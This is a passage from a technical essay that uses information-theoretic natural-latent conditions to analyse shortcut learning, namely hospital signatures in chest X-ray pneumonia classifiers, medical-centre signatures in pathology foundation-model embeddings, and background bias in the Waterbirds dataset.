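| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for the very high rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

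Before training the network that identifies an X-ray's source, Zech and colleagues trained others to detect pneumonia, using data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table below gives each network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
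|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital each did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those estimates are imprecise. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the two hospitals were tested separately. The pooled test includes many comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to get most of these right.

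Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images at all. The AUC was 0.861. Their counts explain the figure. About 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of those without it. A ranking that puts every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with ties broken at random, therefore has an expected AUC of

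$$\frac{1 + 0.915 - 0.201}{2} \approx 0.857$$

Based on the same counts, the uncertainty about whether a patient in the pooled data has pneumonia is 0.48 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces it by 0.15 bits, or about a third.

In another experiment, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%.

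| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates differed, the networks did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. With equal rates, the two scores were almost the same. All five sets came from the same scanners and procedures, so the hospital should have been about equally visible in each. In the balanced set, however, the hospital did not predict the label, so relying on it would not have helped a network. The images determine whether the hospital is a natural latent over the parts of an X-ray, but whether it becomes a shortcut depends largely on the labels.

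### The problem in newer datasets

The same pattern appears in later work on larger collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on the other three. Each dataset came from a single institution or health system. One of the networks trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, had an average AUC of 0.944 over six diagnostic categories when tested on new PadChest images. Its average fell to 0.814 on the NIH images, 0.646 on CheXpert (from Stanford), and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR (from a hospital in Boston).

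Not every transfer failed. A network trained on the NIH images scored 0.913 on its own dataset and 0.895 on PadChest. A fall in performance can also have causes other than hospital signatures, such as differences in patients or labelling, and the two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the labels often disagreed with them. But differences in labelling software cannot fully explain the falls, because networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored between 0.498 and 0.582 on CheXpert, little better than guessing, even though both datasets used the same program to extract their labels.

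Rafferty and Rajan also trained a classifier to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, and it was nearly perfect. They used only X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front. This removes one well-known clue, because portable scans usually use the opposite direction, which changes the apparent size of the heart. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), making a network insensitive to beam direction improved its detection of pneumonia at other hospitals. Beam direction is therefore part of the problem, but datasets remain easy to tell apart without it.

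### A metal token and a whole hospital

Two features could let a network identify the hospital, and they differ in how well they meet the redundancy condition. One is a metal token that radiology technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, and that appears near a corner of the image. The tokens often differed between hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that their network had learned to detect them and that they were particularly influential.

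When the observables are the regions of one X-ray, a feature that occupies one corner fails redundancy. A region in the middle of the lung contains no part of the token. If the token were the only clue to the hospital, an observer who saw only that region would still have the full 0.85 bits of uncertainty about which hospital took the X-ray in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data.

Hospital identity is a broader variable. Detectors, exposure settings, patient positioning and file processing can all leave traces far from the token. If those traces were clear enough in every region, hospital identity would be a redund. Because each hospital uses its own style of token, an observer might then even be able to guess that style from a region of lung, but not the token's exact position or angle.

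To find which parts of an X-ray identified the hospital, Zech and colleagues used the last layer of their network, which represents an image as a grid of 7 × 7 cells. For each cell, they calculated the probability that the network would assign to NIH from that cell alone. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells gave a probability of at least 95%, with a range of 21 to 49. The corners contributed most strongly, but they concluded that the network did not need the token.

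This evidence suggests redundancy but has important gaps. Earlier layers combine information from a wide surrounding area, so a last-layer cell over the lung could respond to a token elsewhere. The 95% is also the network's own confidence, and Zech and colleagues did not measure how often single cells were right. Even if the confidence were accurate, a cell at the threshold would leave up to 0.29 bits of uncertainty about which of two hospitals the image came from, and about 13 cells in an average image fell below the threshold.

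### Why whole-image accuracy is not enough

The 99.95% accuracy does not prove redundancy, because it was measured on all 49 regions together. A network could reach it by using only the token in one corner, even if the other 48 regions gave no information about the hospital.

A classifier could also reach high accuracy by adding up weak clues. Suppose there are two equally common hospitals, and each of the 49 regions points to the correct one 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the regions would be right for 99.8% of images. But each region alone would leave 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the hospital, so the hospital would be a very poor redund. High accuracy on the whole image is necessary but not sufficient for redundancy, since the image contains everything that its regions contain.

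Dack and Dai (2025, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*) came closer to testing separate regions by removing some of the information in the images. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of the four datasets that Rafferty and Rajan used, saved them all in one format with the same compression, and resized them. They trained networks to identify an image's source dataset from several altered versions of the images. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for their best network. Guessing would give about 25%.

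| What the network could see | Score |
|---|---|
| The lung area, with the top corners blacked out | 99.28% |
| Only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 98.96% |
| Only the outlines of organs and bones | 88.62% |
| The lung area, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.81% |
| The lung area, with every pixel shuffled | 62.52% |

The datasets are easy to separate even with the corners blacked out, which removes most tokens. The outlines contain no texture or brightness, but the score using them was still nearly 89%. Positioning and cropping probably explain some of this, because the lungs fill more of the picture in PadChest than in the other datasets. Shuffling the pixels leaves only the mixture of bright and dark values, which still helped distinguish the datasets even though Dack and Dai had already given every image the same average brightness and contrast.

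The shuffled-patch test gives the most direct evidence about redundancy. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the chest but preserves the detail inside each patch, and the score hardly fell, so the clues must be largely local. But the network still received all the patches at once, and it might have combined weak evidence from many of them or used strong evidence from a few. Neither Dack and Dai nor Zech and colleagues trained a classifier on one isolated region at a time.

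To run that experiment, a researcher would train a separate classifier on each region of the image and measure its average log loss on new X-rays, in bits. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, and its expected value is at least $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, so a low loss for every region would establish redundancy. A high loss would be less conclusive, since a better classifier might extract more information from the same region.

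Studies of other kinds of scan use controls that such an experiment should include. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a classifier for identifying which of three datasets a breast X-ray came from. All the images go through the same preprocessing, so any differences the classifier uses must remain after that step. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compares a pretrained model for brain scans with two controls, an untrained model and the raw images. As its title states, the site can be decoded before pretraining. This matters because the conditions for a natural latent concern the data, regardless of what a particular model has learned.

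"Site" in the brain-scan study covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. The same ambiguity affects chest X-rays. Patients at Mount Sinai averaged 63 years old and those at NIH 47, so a region that shows signs of age also gives some information about the hospital. A classifier for single regions might therefore succeed partly by detecting differences between the patients. That would count toward redundancy, but it would be a different finding from detecting a trace of the equipment.

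### What regions share within one hospital

Even if every region revealed the hospital perfectly, the hospital alone would not be a natural latent over the regions. It would fail mediation because the regions also share information about the patient. For example, a large patient has a large chest on both sides, and ageing affects bones throughout the image.

The patient's sex is enough to show how large the error is. Women made up 44.8% of the Mount Sinai patients in the study and 43.5% of those at NIH, so knowing the hospital leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about sex. If the left and right halves of the chest each reveal it, then

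$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \text{hospital}) \ge H(\text{sex} \mid \text{hospital}) \approx 0.99 \text{ bits}$$

The hospital an X-ray came from carries only 0.85 bits of information in the pooled data. Sex alone accounts for more than 0.85 bits of the shared information that the hospital leaves unexplained, and age, body size and any disease that affects both lungs add to that.

The hospital could still be part of a larger natural latent that includes these other features, if one exists. Such a latent is unlikely when the regions are small. Two neighbouring squares may share a rib that crosses their border, and a mediator has to account for it, but the rib's exact position can't be inferred from a distant square. Large, well-separated regions, like the chunks of gas in the standard example, are more promising.

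A model that accounts for all the dependence between regions must encode the hospital if two regions each reveal it, even if the other 47 reveal nothing and there is no natural latent. The model's latent makes all 49 regions independent, so it also makes those two independent. The theorem that a mediator determines every redund needs only two regions, so it applies to this pair and implies that the latent determines the hospital.

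The strength of this guarantee depends on how well each region predicts the hospital. If a classifier can tell NIH from Mount Sinai with 99% accuracy from either region alone, each region leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the hospital, and an exact mediator determines the hospital to within 0.16 bits. At 95% accuracy, the bound rises to 0.57 bits, compared with the hospital's total entropy of 0.85 bits. At 70%, the bound exceeds that total, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

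The theorem does not predict that a pneumonia classifier will represent the hospital, because the classifier is not a mediator between regions and doesn't need to account for the resemblance between the two sides of the chest. In the experiment with engineered pneumonia rates, the hospital was useful to the networks because it correlated with the label.

### A cloudy patch in one lung

If pneumonia appears as an opacity (a cloudy area) covering three of the 49 regions, those three may show it clearly. The other 46 contain no part of it, so the opacity fails the redundancy condition for the same reason as the metal token.

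The remaining regions carry some information about pneumonia, but only because of the hospital. A region that reveals the hospital and nothing else relevant reduces the uncertainty about pneumonia from 0.48 bits to 0.32, leaving two-thirds of it. A region that identifies the hospital with 99% accuracy leaves at most a tenth of the uncertainty about the hospital, and one with 95% accuracy leaves about a third. On this division of the data, the spurious feature scores better than the core feature.

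Comparing proportions matters here because raw errors in bits are misleading for rare diseases. Among the NIH patients alone, there are only 0.09 bits of uncertainty about whether someone has pneumonia, so a region with no information about the disease would miss redundancy by only 0.09 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, pneumonia would count as an approximate redund at NIH, even though most regions of an X-ray contain no information about it. This happens because a rare feature is nearly constant, and a constant is always a redund.

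Some diseases would come closer to satisfying redundancy than a local pneumonia would. Fluid from heart failure often clouds both lungs, and an enlarged heart extends across the middle of the chest. If the observables were the left and right halves of the image, either condition might nearly satisfy it. Features that extend across the image are more likely to pass the test, whatever their medical importance.

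The mediator theorem similarly implies that any mediator must encode the hospital if two regions clearly reveal it, and an opacity if it clearly crosses two regions. An opacity inside a single region may have no effect on the others, so a model could account for all the dependence between regions and still omit a small lesion.

### Changing the observables

A defender of natural latents could fairly object that nobody should expect to find a disease by comparing parts of one X-ray. Doctors learn about pneumonia from repeated scans, laboratory tests and the course of an illness. Wentworth and Lorell allow any division of the data that the agents agree on, so the disease might be redundant across these other observables.

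The best case for this is two X-rays of the same patient taken on consecutive days. If the illness has not changed much, both show the opacity, and the disease may become a good redund. But both also show the patient's anatomy and, if the patient has not changed hospitals, the same hospital's signature. The shared information would therefore include both the disease and the hospital.

If the second X-ray were taken at a hospital chosen independently of the first, neither image would reveal where the other was taken, so the hospital would fail redundancy. But someone would have to arrange the scans this way, and they would do so because they had already judged the hospital irrelevant.

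A blood sample shows nothing of the X-ray machine, so a laboratory result might reveal little about the hospital. The pooled counts give a rough idea of how little. Even with the extreme difference in pneumonia rates, knowing a patient's pneumonia label leaves 0.69 of the 0.85 bits of uncertainty about where the X-ray came from. The hospital would therefore be a poor redund over an X-ray and a test result, unless the result also included a clue to the hospital, such as a local reference range.

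The disease must still be clear from each observable separately, which is also difficult. Zech and colleagues note that a positive X-ray is necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing pneumonia, which also depends on the patient's symptoms. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, which combines X-rays with blood tests, indicates how much images leave uncertain. On a public dataset from Guangzhou, the best image classifier had an F1 score of 0.949 for normal X-rays, 0.866 for bacterial pneumonia and 0.711 for viral pneumonia. A second dataset, from a hospital in Hainan, used tests for the pathogen as well as radiology and clinical diagnosis to determine the type. One network's average score was 0.19 lower on this dataset than on the first, and its score for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. If images cannot reliably distinguish the two types, the type of pneumonia is not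 a redund over images and blood tests, although whether a child has pneumonia at all comes closer to being one.

Choosing different observables can also strengthen the signature. Each observable can be a complete X-ray, paired with another from the same hospital but a different patient, with the two patients chosen independently. The hospital is then an exact mediator, as the farm was for the animal photographs. Whole-image accuracy is also the right measure of redundancy for these pairs. Zech and colleagues' network misidentified the source of 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on uncertainty, an image from one of these two hospitals leaves at most about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about which hospital it came from.

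For pairs of X-rays from different patients at the same hospital, the hospital by itself is a natural latent to within a hundredth of a bit. The disease is far from being one, because one patient's X-ray gives no information about another patient's lungs beyond the pneumonia rate at their hospital. Anyone who stores X-rays by hospital can make such pairs.

Departments within a single hospital can also have their own signatures. Within Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than the emergency patients (32.8%). The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with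 black and white reversed. If both X-rays in each pair came from the same department, the natural latent would be the department, and it would include whether black and white were reversed.

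## Tissue slides and models trained without labels

In the pneumonia study, information about the hospital helped the networks predict the labels. In digital pathology, the computer analysis of microscope images of tissue, models trained on millions of images without labels also pick up where an image came from. These images are divided into small pieces that a model processes separately, so researchers can measure how much a single piece reveals about the image's origin.

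### One slide, thousands of tiles

To make a slide, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts it into thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner produces an image too large for most neural networks to process whole, so software cuts it into square tiles. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, used tiles 302 micrometres wide. A square centimetre of tissue yields about 1,100 such tiles, or several thousand smaller ones at higher magnification.

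Each step in preparing and scanning a slide can affect the image. Freezing and formalin produce different artefacts in the tissue, the colour of a stain depends on its recipe and how long it is left on, and scanners differ in calibration and file compression. Unlike the metal token on an X-ray, these effects can appear in every tile that contains tissue. So if the tiles are the observables, the medical centre that supplied the slide is a promising candidate for a redund.

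Howard and colleagues used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. For each of six cancer types, they trained a network to identify the site that had submitted a slide. The average AUC for separating one site from the rest ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network that received only clinical characteristics of the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so differences in these characteristics between sites explain little of the result.

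Colour normalisation, which adjusts images toward a common palette, did not remove the signal. The AUC stayed above 0.850 for every cancer type and every method that Howard and colleagues tried, including conversion to greyscale. Normalisation made some colour statistics more similar between sites, but texture still varied considerably. In a separate test on slides from one hospital, they increased the hue, saturation and brightness of a chosen group by up to 5%. A network could then identify the group perfectly, and no normalisation method brought the AUC below 0.934.

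A network that recognises which site a slide came from can use whatever is typical of that site's patients to make predictions. Howard and colleagues compared tests where a site's slides could appear in both the training and test data with tests where they could appear in only one. Keeping each site's slides together lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 across 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features. Networks could no longer detect 20 of the 56 features they could predict when sites were mixed.

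| Feature | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

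Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade in kidney cancer and oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer, hardly changed.

### Models that train on tiles alone

Howard and colleagues' networks learned from labels, which gave either the site itself or a feature that varied between sites. Pathology foundation models are large networks that usually train on unlabelled tiles. They convert each tile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs can use for diagnosis. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that many recent models use DINOv2 or a close relative. DINOv2 shows a network several crops of the same image, with altered colours, and trains it to produce matching outputs for them, without any reference to the hospital the image came from.

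de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 TCGA tiles from five centres and five cancer types. They trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings. With Phikon-v2, the classifier named a tile's centre with 99.3% accuracy and its cancer type with 83%. For the other foundation models, the accuracy for the centre was at least 93%.

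de Jong and colleagues also looked at how each model arranges its embeddings. For every tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings and defined a robustness index:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work to 20 models with PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The revised index leaves out neighbours that match the tile in both biology and centre, or in neither:

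$$R = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours with other biology from the same centre. A score of 1 would mean that all the counted neighbours match on biology rather than centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Model size alone may help less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve models under eleven kinds of image disturbance and found that mid-sized models were at least as resilient as larger ones.

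The hospital signature can cause a wrong diagnosis. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in PathoROB, describes a model that labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. de Jong and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers that give a tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When such a classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong type, the closest neighbours of that type came from the tile's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

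Kömen and colleagues reduced the risk of these errors by correcting the embeddings afterwards, but could not eliminate it. Another approach penalizes the diagnostic model during training for sensitivity to technical variation. This improved both robustness and accuracy in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), which used 27,042 slides and eight foundation models.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the index when they examined it on Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch centres. Only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to a model's score, because most of a tile's nearest neighbours matched it in both biology and centre. They instead compared distances for every tile. In seven of 20 models, the typical tile was closer to different tissue from its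 own centre than to matching tissue from another centre, and every model had some tiles like this.

### From accuracy to bits

The redundancy condition concerns what can be learned from a single observable, and de Jong and colleagues' accuracies come from single tiles. A foundation model computes each embedding from one tile, so the embedding can't contain information from the rest of the slide, whereas a cell in the X-ray network could contain information from the rest of the image.

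If a classifier chooses among $K$ centres and is wrong with probability $e$, Fano's inequality gives

$$H(\text{centre} \mid \text{tile}) \le h(e) + e \log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. The first term covers the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right. The second covers the uncertainty about the true centre when it is wrong, on the worst-case assumption that all the other centres are equally likely.

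Each of the five centres supplied between 15% and 25% of the 2,000 tiles, so the centre has an entropy of 2.29 bits.

| Model that supplied the embedding | Accuracy for the centre | Upper bound on remaining uncertainty | Share of 2.29 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 0.07 bits | 3% |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 0.13 bits | 6% |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.34 bits | 15% |
| Virchow | 93.2% | 0.49 bits | 22% |

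The smallest of these bounds applies to the tiles themselves, because Phikon-v2's embedding is computed from the tile and so can't contain information about the centre that the tile lacks. The centre therefore falls short of redundancy by at most 0.07 bits. The lower accuracy with Virchow shows only that this classifier has more difficulty predicting the centre from Virchow's embedding. Converting the 83% accuracy for cancer type in the same way gives a bound of 1.00 bits, although a better classifier might lower it.

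The bound of 0.07 bits is an average over tiles that de Jong and colleagues had inspected to exclude blank or abnormal ones, and a blank tile might reveal much less. The bound also rests on only about 14 errors. The researchers do not state whether tiles from the same slide appeared in both the training and test data. If so, the classifier may have recognised individual slides. The bound would still hold for this collection, since recognising a slide is enough to identify its centre, but it might not hold for new slides from the same centres.

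With these caveats, the mediator theorem implies that any latent making two tiles from a slide independent must determine the centre to within 0.15 bits, out of 2.29.

### What the tiles share besides the centre

Tiles from one slide, like regions of one X-ray, also share a patient and a disease, so the centre alone is a poor mediator. In de Jong and colleagues' dataset, knowing the centre reduces uncertainty about the cancer type only from 2.29 bits to 2.04. If every tile revealed the cancer type with certainty, the centre would fail the mediation condition by at least 2.04 bits.

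Real tiles are less clear, but we can make a rough estimate for the two centres that supplied all five cancer types. Suppose predictions of cancer type from Phikon-v2's embeddings are right 83% of the time at these centres, and the errors are independent and evenly spread over the other four types. The predictions for two tiles from one slide then share 0.83 bits of information that the centre does not explain. If the classifier tends to make the same mistake on both tiles, the predictions share even more. Tiles from one slide may also share the patient's age, section thickness and stain batch.

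The slide's identity accounts for all of this. If each observable is a tile chosen at random from the same slide, the tiles are independent given the slide's identity, so that identity is an exact mediator. The 2,000 tiles came from 200 slides, which gives the slide's identity an entropy of 7.64 bits. If a single tile could identify its slide, the slide's identity would be a natural latent, and it would include both the centre and the cancer type. De Jong and colleagues did not measure how well a single tile identifies its slide.

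If the two tiles come from different slides drawn independently from the same centre, the centre is an exact mediator, as the hospital was for X-rays from different patients. Its redundancy error is at most 0.07 bits, so over these pairs the centre alone is very nearly a natural latent.

The scanner may be the most prominent part of the signature. Three of the five Camelyon centres used the same scanner model, and the other two each used a different one. When Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings along their two main directions of variation, the three centres with the shared scanner model formed a single cluster and the other two formed one each. If the five centres were equally common, knowing the scanner model would leave 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the centre. But Grisi and colleagues could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's nearest neighbours with 99.9% balanced accuracy,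 which weights each centre equally, so the embeddings must contain information about the centre beyond the scanner model.

### Convergence without labels

The pathology models seem to have converged on a natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell expect, though it is a variable that nobody wanted them to learn. Using each of the 20 models, Grisi and colleagues could identify the Camelyon centre at a balanced accuracy between 91% and 100%. However, many of these models share a training method, and some share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated learners would be.

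A simpler explanation is that staining and scanning alter the colour and texture of a whole image, and any network that describes images well may retain such a strong signal, whether or not it is part of a natural latent. de Jong and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection, that we should expect learning without labels to capture any real difference between images.

Networks trained on other kinds of image support the simpler explanation. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary photographs, and its embeddings predicted the Camelyon centre with 91.2% balanced accuracy, just below the lowest figure for a pathology model, 91.3%. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network trained on non-medical objects distinguished more than 140 TCGA sites with 70% accuracy. Nothing in either network's training would have led it to represent the natural latents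 of tissue slides, yet both retained much of the signature.

Training on slides does seem to make the signature clearer. Sixteen of the 20 pathology models exceeded 95% on Camelyon, and a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA, with the same structure as the one trained on non-medical objects, reached 86% on the TCGA sites. This is consistent with the models learning natural latents, but also with training on slides simply making networks better at distinguishing slides. The pathology models were also better than DINOv2-B at recognising tumours, with balanced accuracies between 93% and 99% compared with 92%.

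The tumour results also show that the models keep more than what the tiles of a slide have in common. A metastasis may fill some tiles of a lymph node slide and be absent from others, so whether one tile contains a tumour is not redundant across the slide, yet the models encode it well. This is probably because DINOv2 training compares crops of a single tile, and both the tumour and the staining may be visible in every crop. The relevant observables for these models are therefore probably the crops.

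This makes the two explanations harder to distinguish, because a strong signal that covers a whole tile is also redundant across its crops. An experiment could separate them by adding two artificial marks to the training tiles, a faint texture over the whole tile and a conspicuous spot in one place. If redundancy matters most, the model should retain the texture and tend to lose the spot, which many crops would miss. If signal strength matters most, it should retain the spot more reliably. None of the pathology studies described here included this experiment.

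Further training can make the centre much less prominent. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, which raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87 and generally improved performance on other tasks. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles formed clusters that partly matched the centres and did not match tumour status at all. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched tumour status and were almost unrelated to the centres, even though the fine-tuning used no data from any of the five centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every model, with scores converging toward about 0.9.

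One way to train for this is to use aligned scans of the same tissue from two scanners, a technique that Filiot and colleagues describe in earlier work. Only the information about the tissue is redundant across each pair, so training a model to keep what the scans share doesn't require it to encode the scanner. As with the X-rays from different hospitals, though, someone must first judge the scanner irrelevant and choose the pairs accordingly.

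Pairing images with text might have a similar effect, since a pathologist's report describes the tissue and seldom the scanner. BIFOLD lists models that combine images with reports among the best performers on PathoROB. But the advantage isn't consistent. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues calculated an index of 0.662 for CONCH and 0.366 for MUSK, which both learned from images and text.

The index measures which feature has more influence on the distances between tiles, so it can be high even when the embeddings still contain information about the centre. Virchow2 had one of the highest indices on Camelyon, 0.806, yet the centre could still be predicted from its embeddings with 95.7% balanced accuracy.

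## Backgrounds in photographs of birds and other animals

The Waterbirds dataset is a common test of whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. They created the spurious association between bird and background on purpose and chose its strength, whereas the laboratories that prepared the tissue slides left their signatures by accident. Every picture has a known type of bird and a known type of background, so four counts, one for each combination, are enough to calculate the approximation errors for the two.

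### Birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They took the backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs, using oceans and lakes for water, and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, they put 95% of the birds of each type on the matching background.

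| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classified each bird by its background alone would be right for 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95.0%, and wrong for the other 240. An average can hide this kind of failure, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

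They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with two methods that use each training picture's group. Upweighting shows the network pictures from all four groups equally often. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error on whichever group has the highest error.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
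| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Background alone (from the counts) | 95.0% | 0% |

The result of ordinary training depended heavily on the settings. One network was trained until it classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it got only 60.0% of new pictures right in its worst group. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning to recognise the birds in them. Another network, trained for a single pass through the data, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group, much like the rule that classifies by background. As with Brown and Young's agents, the natural latents of the training distribution cannot explain the difference.

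Researchers still use Waterbirds regularly. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes it among ten datasets used to study the effects of training on a small part of the data. As randomly chosen training subsets got smaller, average accuracy on Waterbirds stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the dataset to test a way of editing CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. A language model rates how strongly each of 4,096 directions in CLIP's weights relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method deletes those that score 3 or more out of 5. Like group DRO, this method works only after someone has named the background as the feature to remove.

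### What one patch shows

The type of scene, like the grass under the cows, is close to a redund over patches of the picture, except for patches that show only sky or bird. If a classifier could tell land from water with 97% accuracy from one patch, that patch would leave at most 0.19 of the 0.83 bits of uncertainty about the background.

This redundancy does not depend on the birds. The photographs in Places had it before anyone pasted birds onto them, and holiday pictures of lakes and forests have it too. It would have remained if the researchers had split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The type of scene is a real feature of photographs, and people have words for it because it is useful in many situations unrelated to birds.

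Mediation fails for the same reason it did for the grass, but pasting simplifies what the bird and the background share. In an ordinary photograph, the same sun lights both and the same lens may blur both, whereas in Waterbirds they come from different photographs. If Sagawa and colleagues assigned scenes at random within each type of bird, and if the pasting left no clues, the cut-out bird and its new background share only the association that the 95% rule created.

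### The background and the label

To measure that association, take the background and the label as the two observables, and the background as the latent. Write $B$ for the background (land or water) and $Y$ for the label (landbird or waterbird). Because the latent is itself one of the two observables, it is an exact mediator, and the only error comes from trying to infer it from the label. Of the landbirds, 184 out of 3,682 are on water, and of the waterbirds, 56 out of 1,113 are on land. With $h$ as in the bounds for tissue tiles, this gives

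$$H(B \mid Y) = \frac{3682}{4795}\,h\!\left(\frac{184}{3682}\right) + \frac{1113}{4795}\,h\!\left(\frac{56}{1113}\right) \approx 0.287 \text{ bits}$$

The background has an entropy of 0.825 bits, and about 35% of that uncertainty remains once the label is known. The background is therefore a rather poor natural latent over this pair. Anyone who translated "waterbird" as "on water" would be wrong for one waterbird in 20.

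For comparison, a constant, which is always a redund, has a mediation error equal to all the information that the background and label share, which is $0.825 - 0.287 = 0.538$ bits. The background's total error is about half of that, so the background does capture something about the pair.

The label is a slightly better candidate. It is also an exact mediator, and its redundancy error is $H(Y \mid B) \approx 0.243$ bits. It has this small advantage because the researchers started with the birds and gave 5% of each type a mismatched background. This split the backgrounds more evenly than the birds, which gave the backgrounds higher entropy. If the researchers had started with the scenes and put a mismatched bird on 5% of each kind, the background would have been the better candidate.

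The next table shows the effect of a stronger or weaker association. The 95% row uses the actual counts, and the other rows keep the same proportion of waterbirds.

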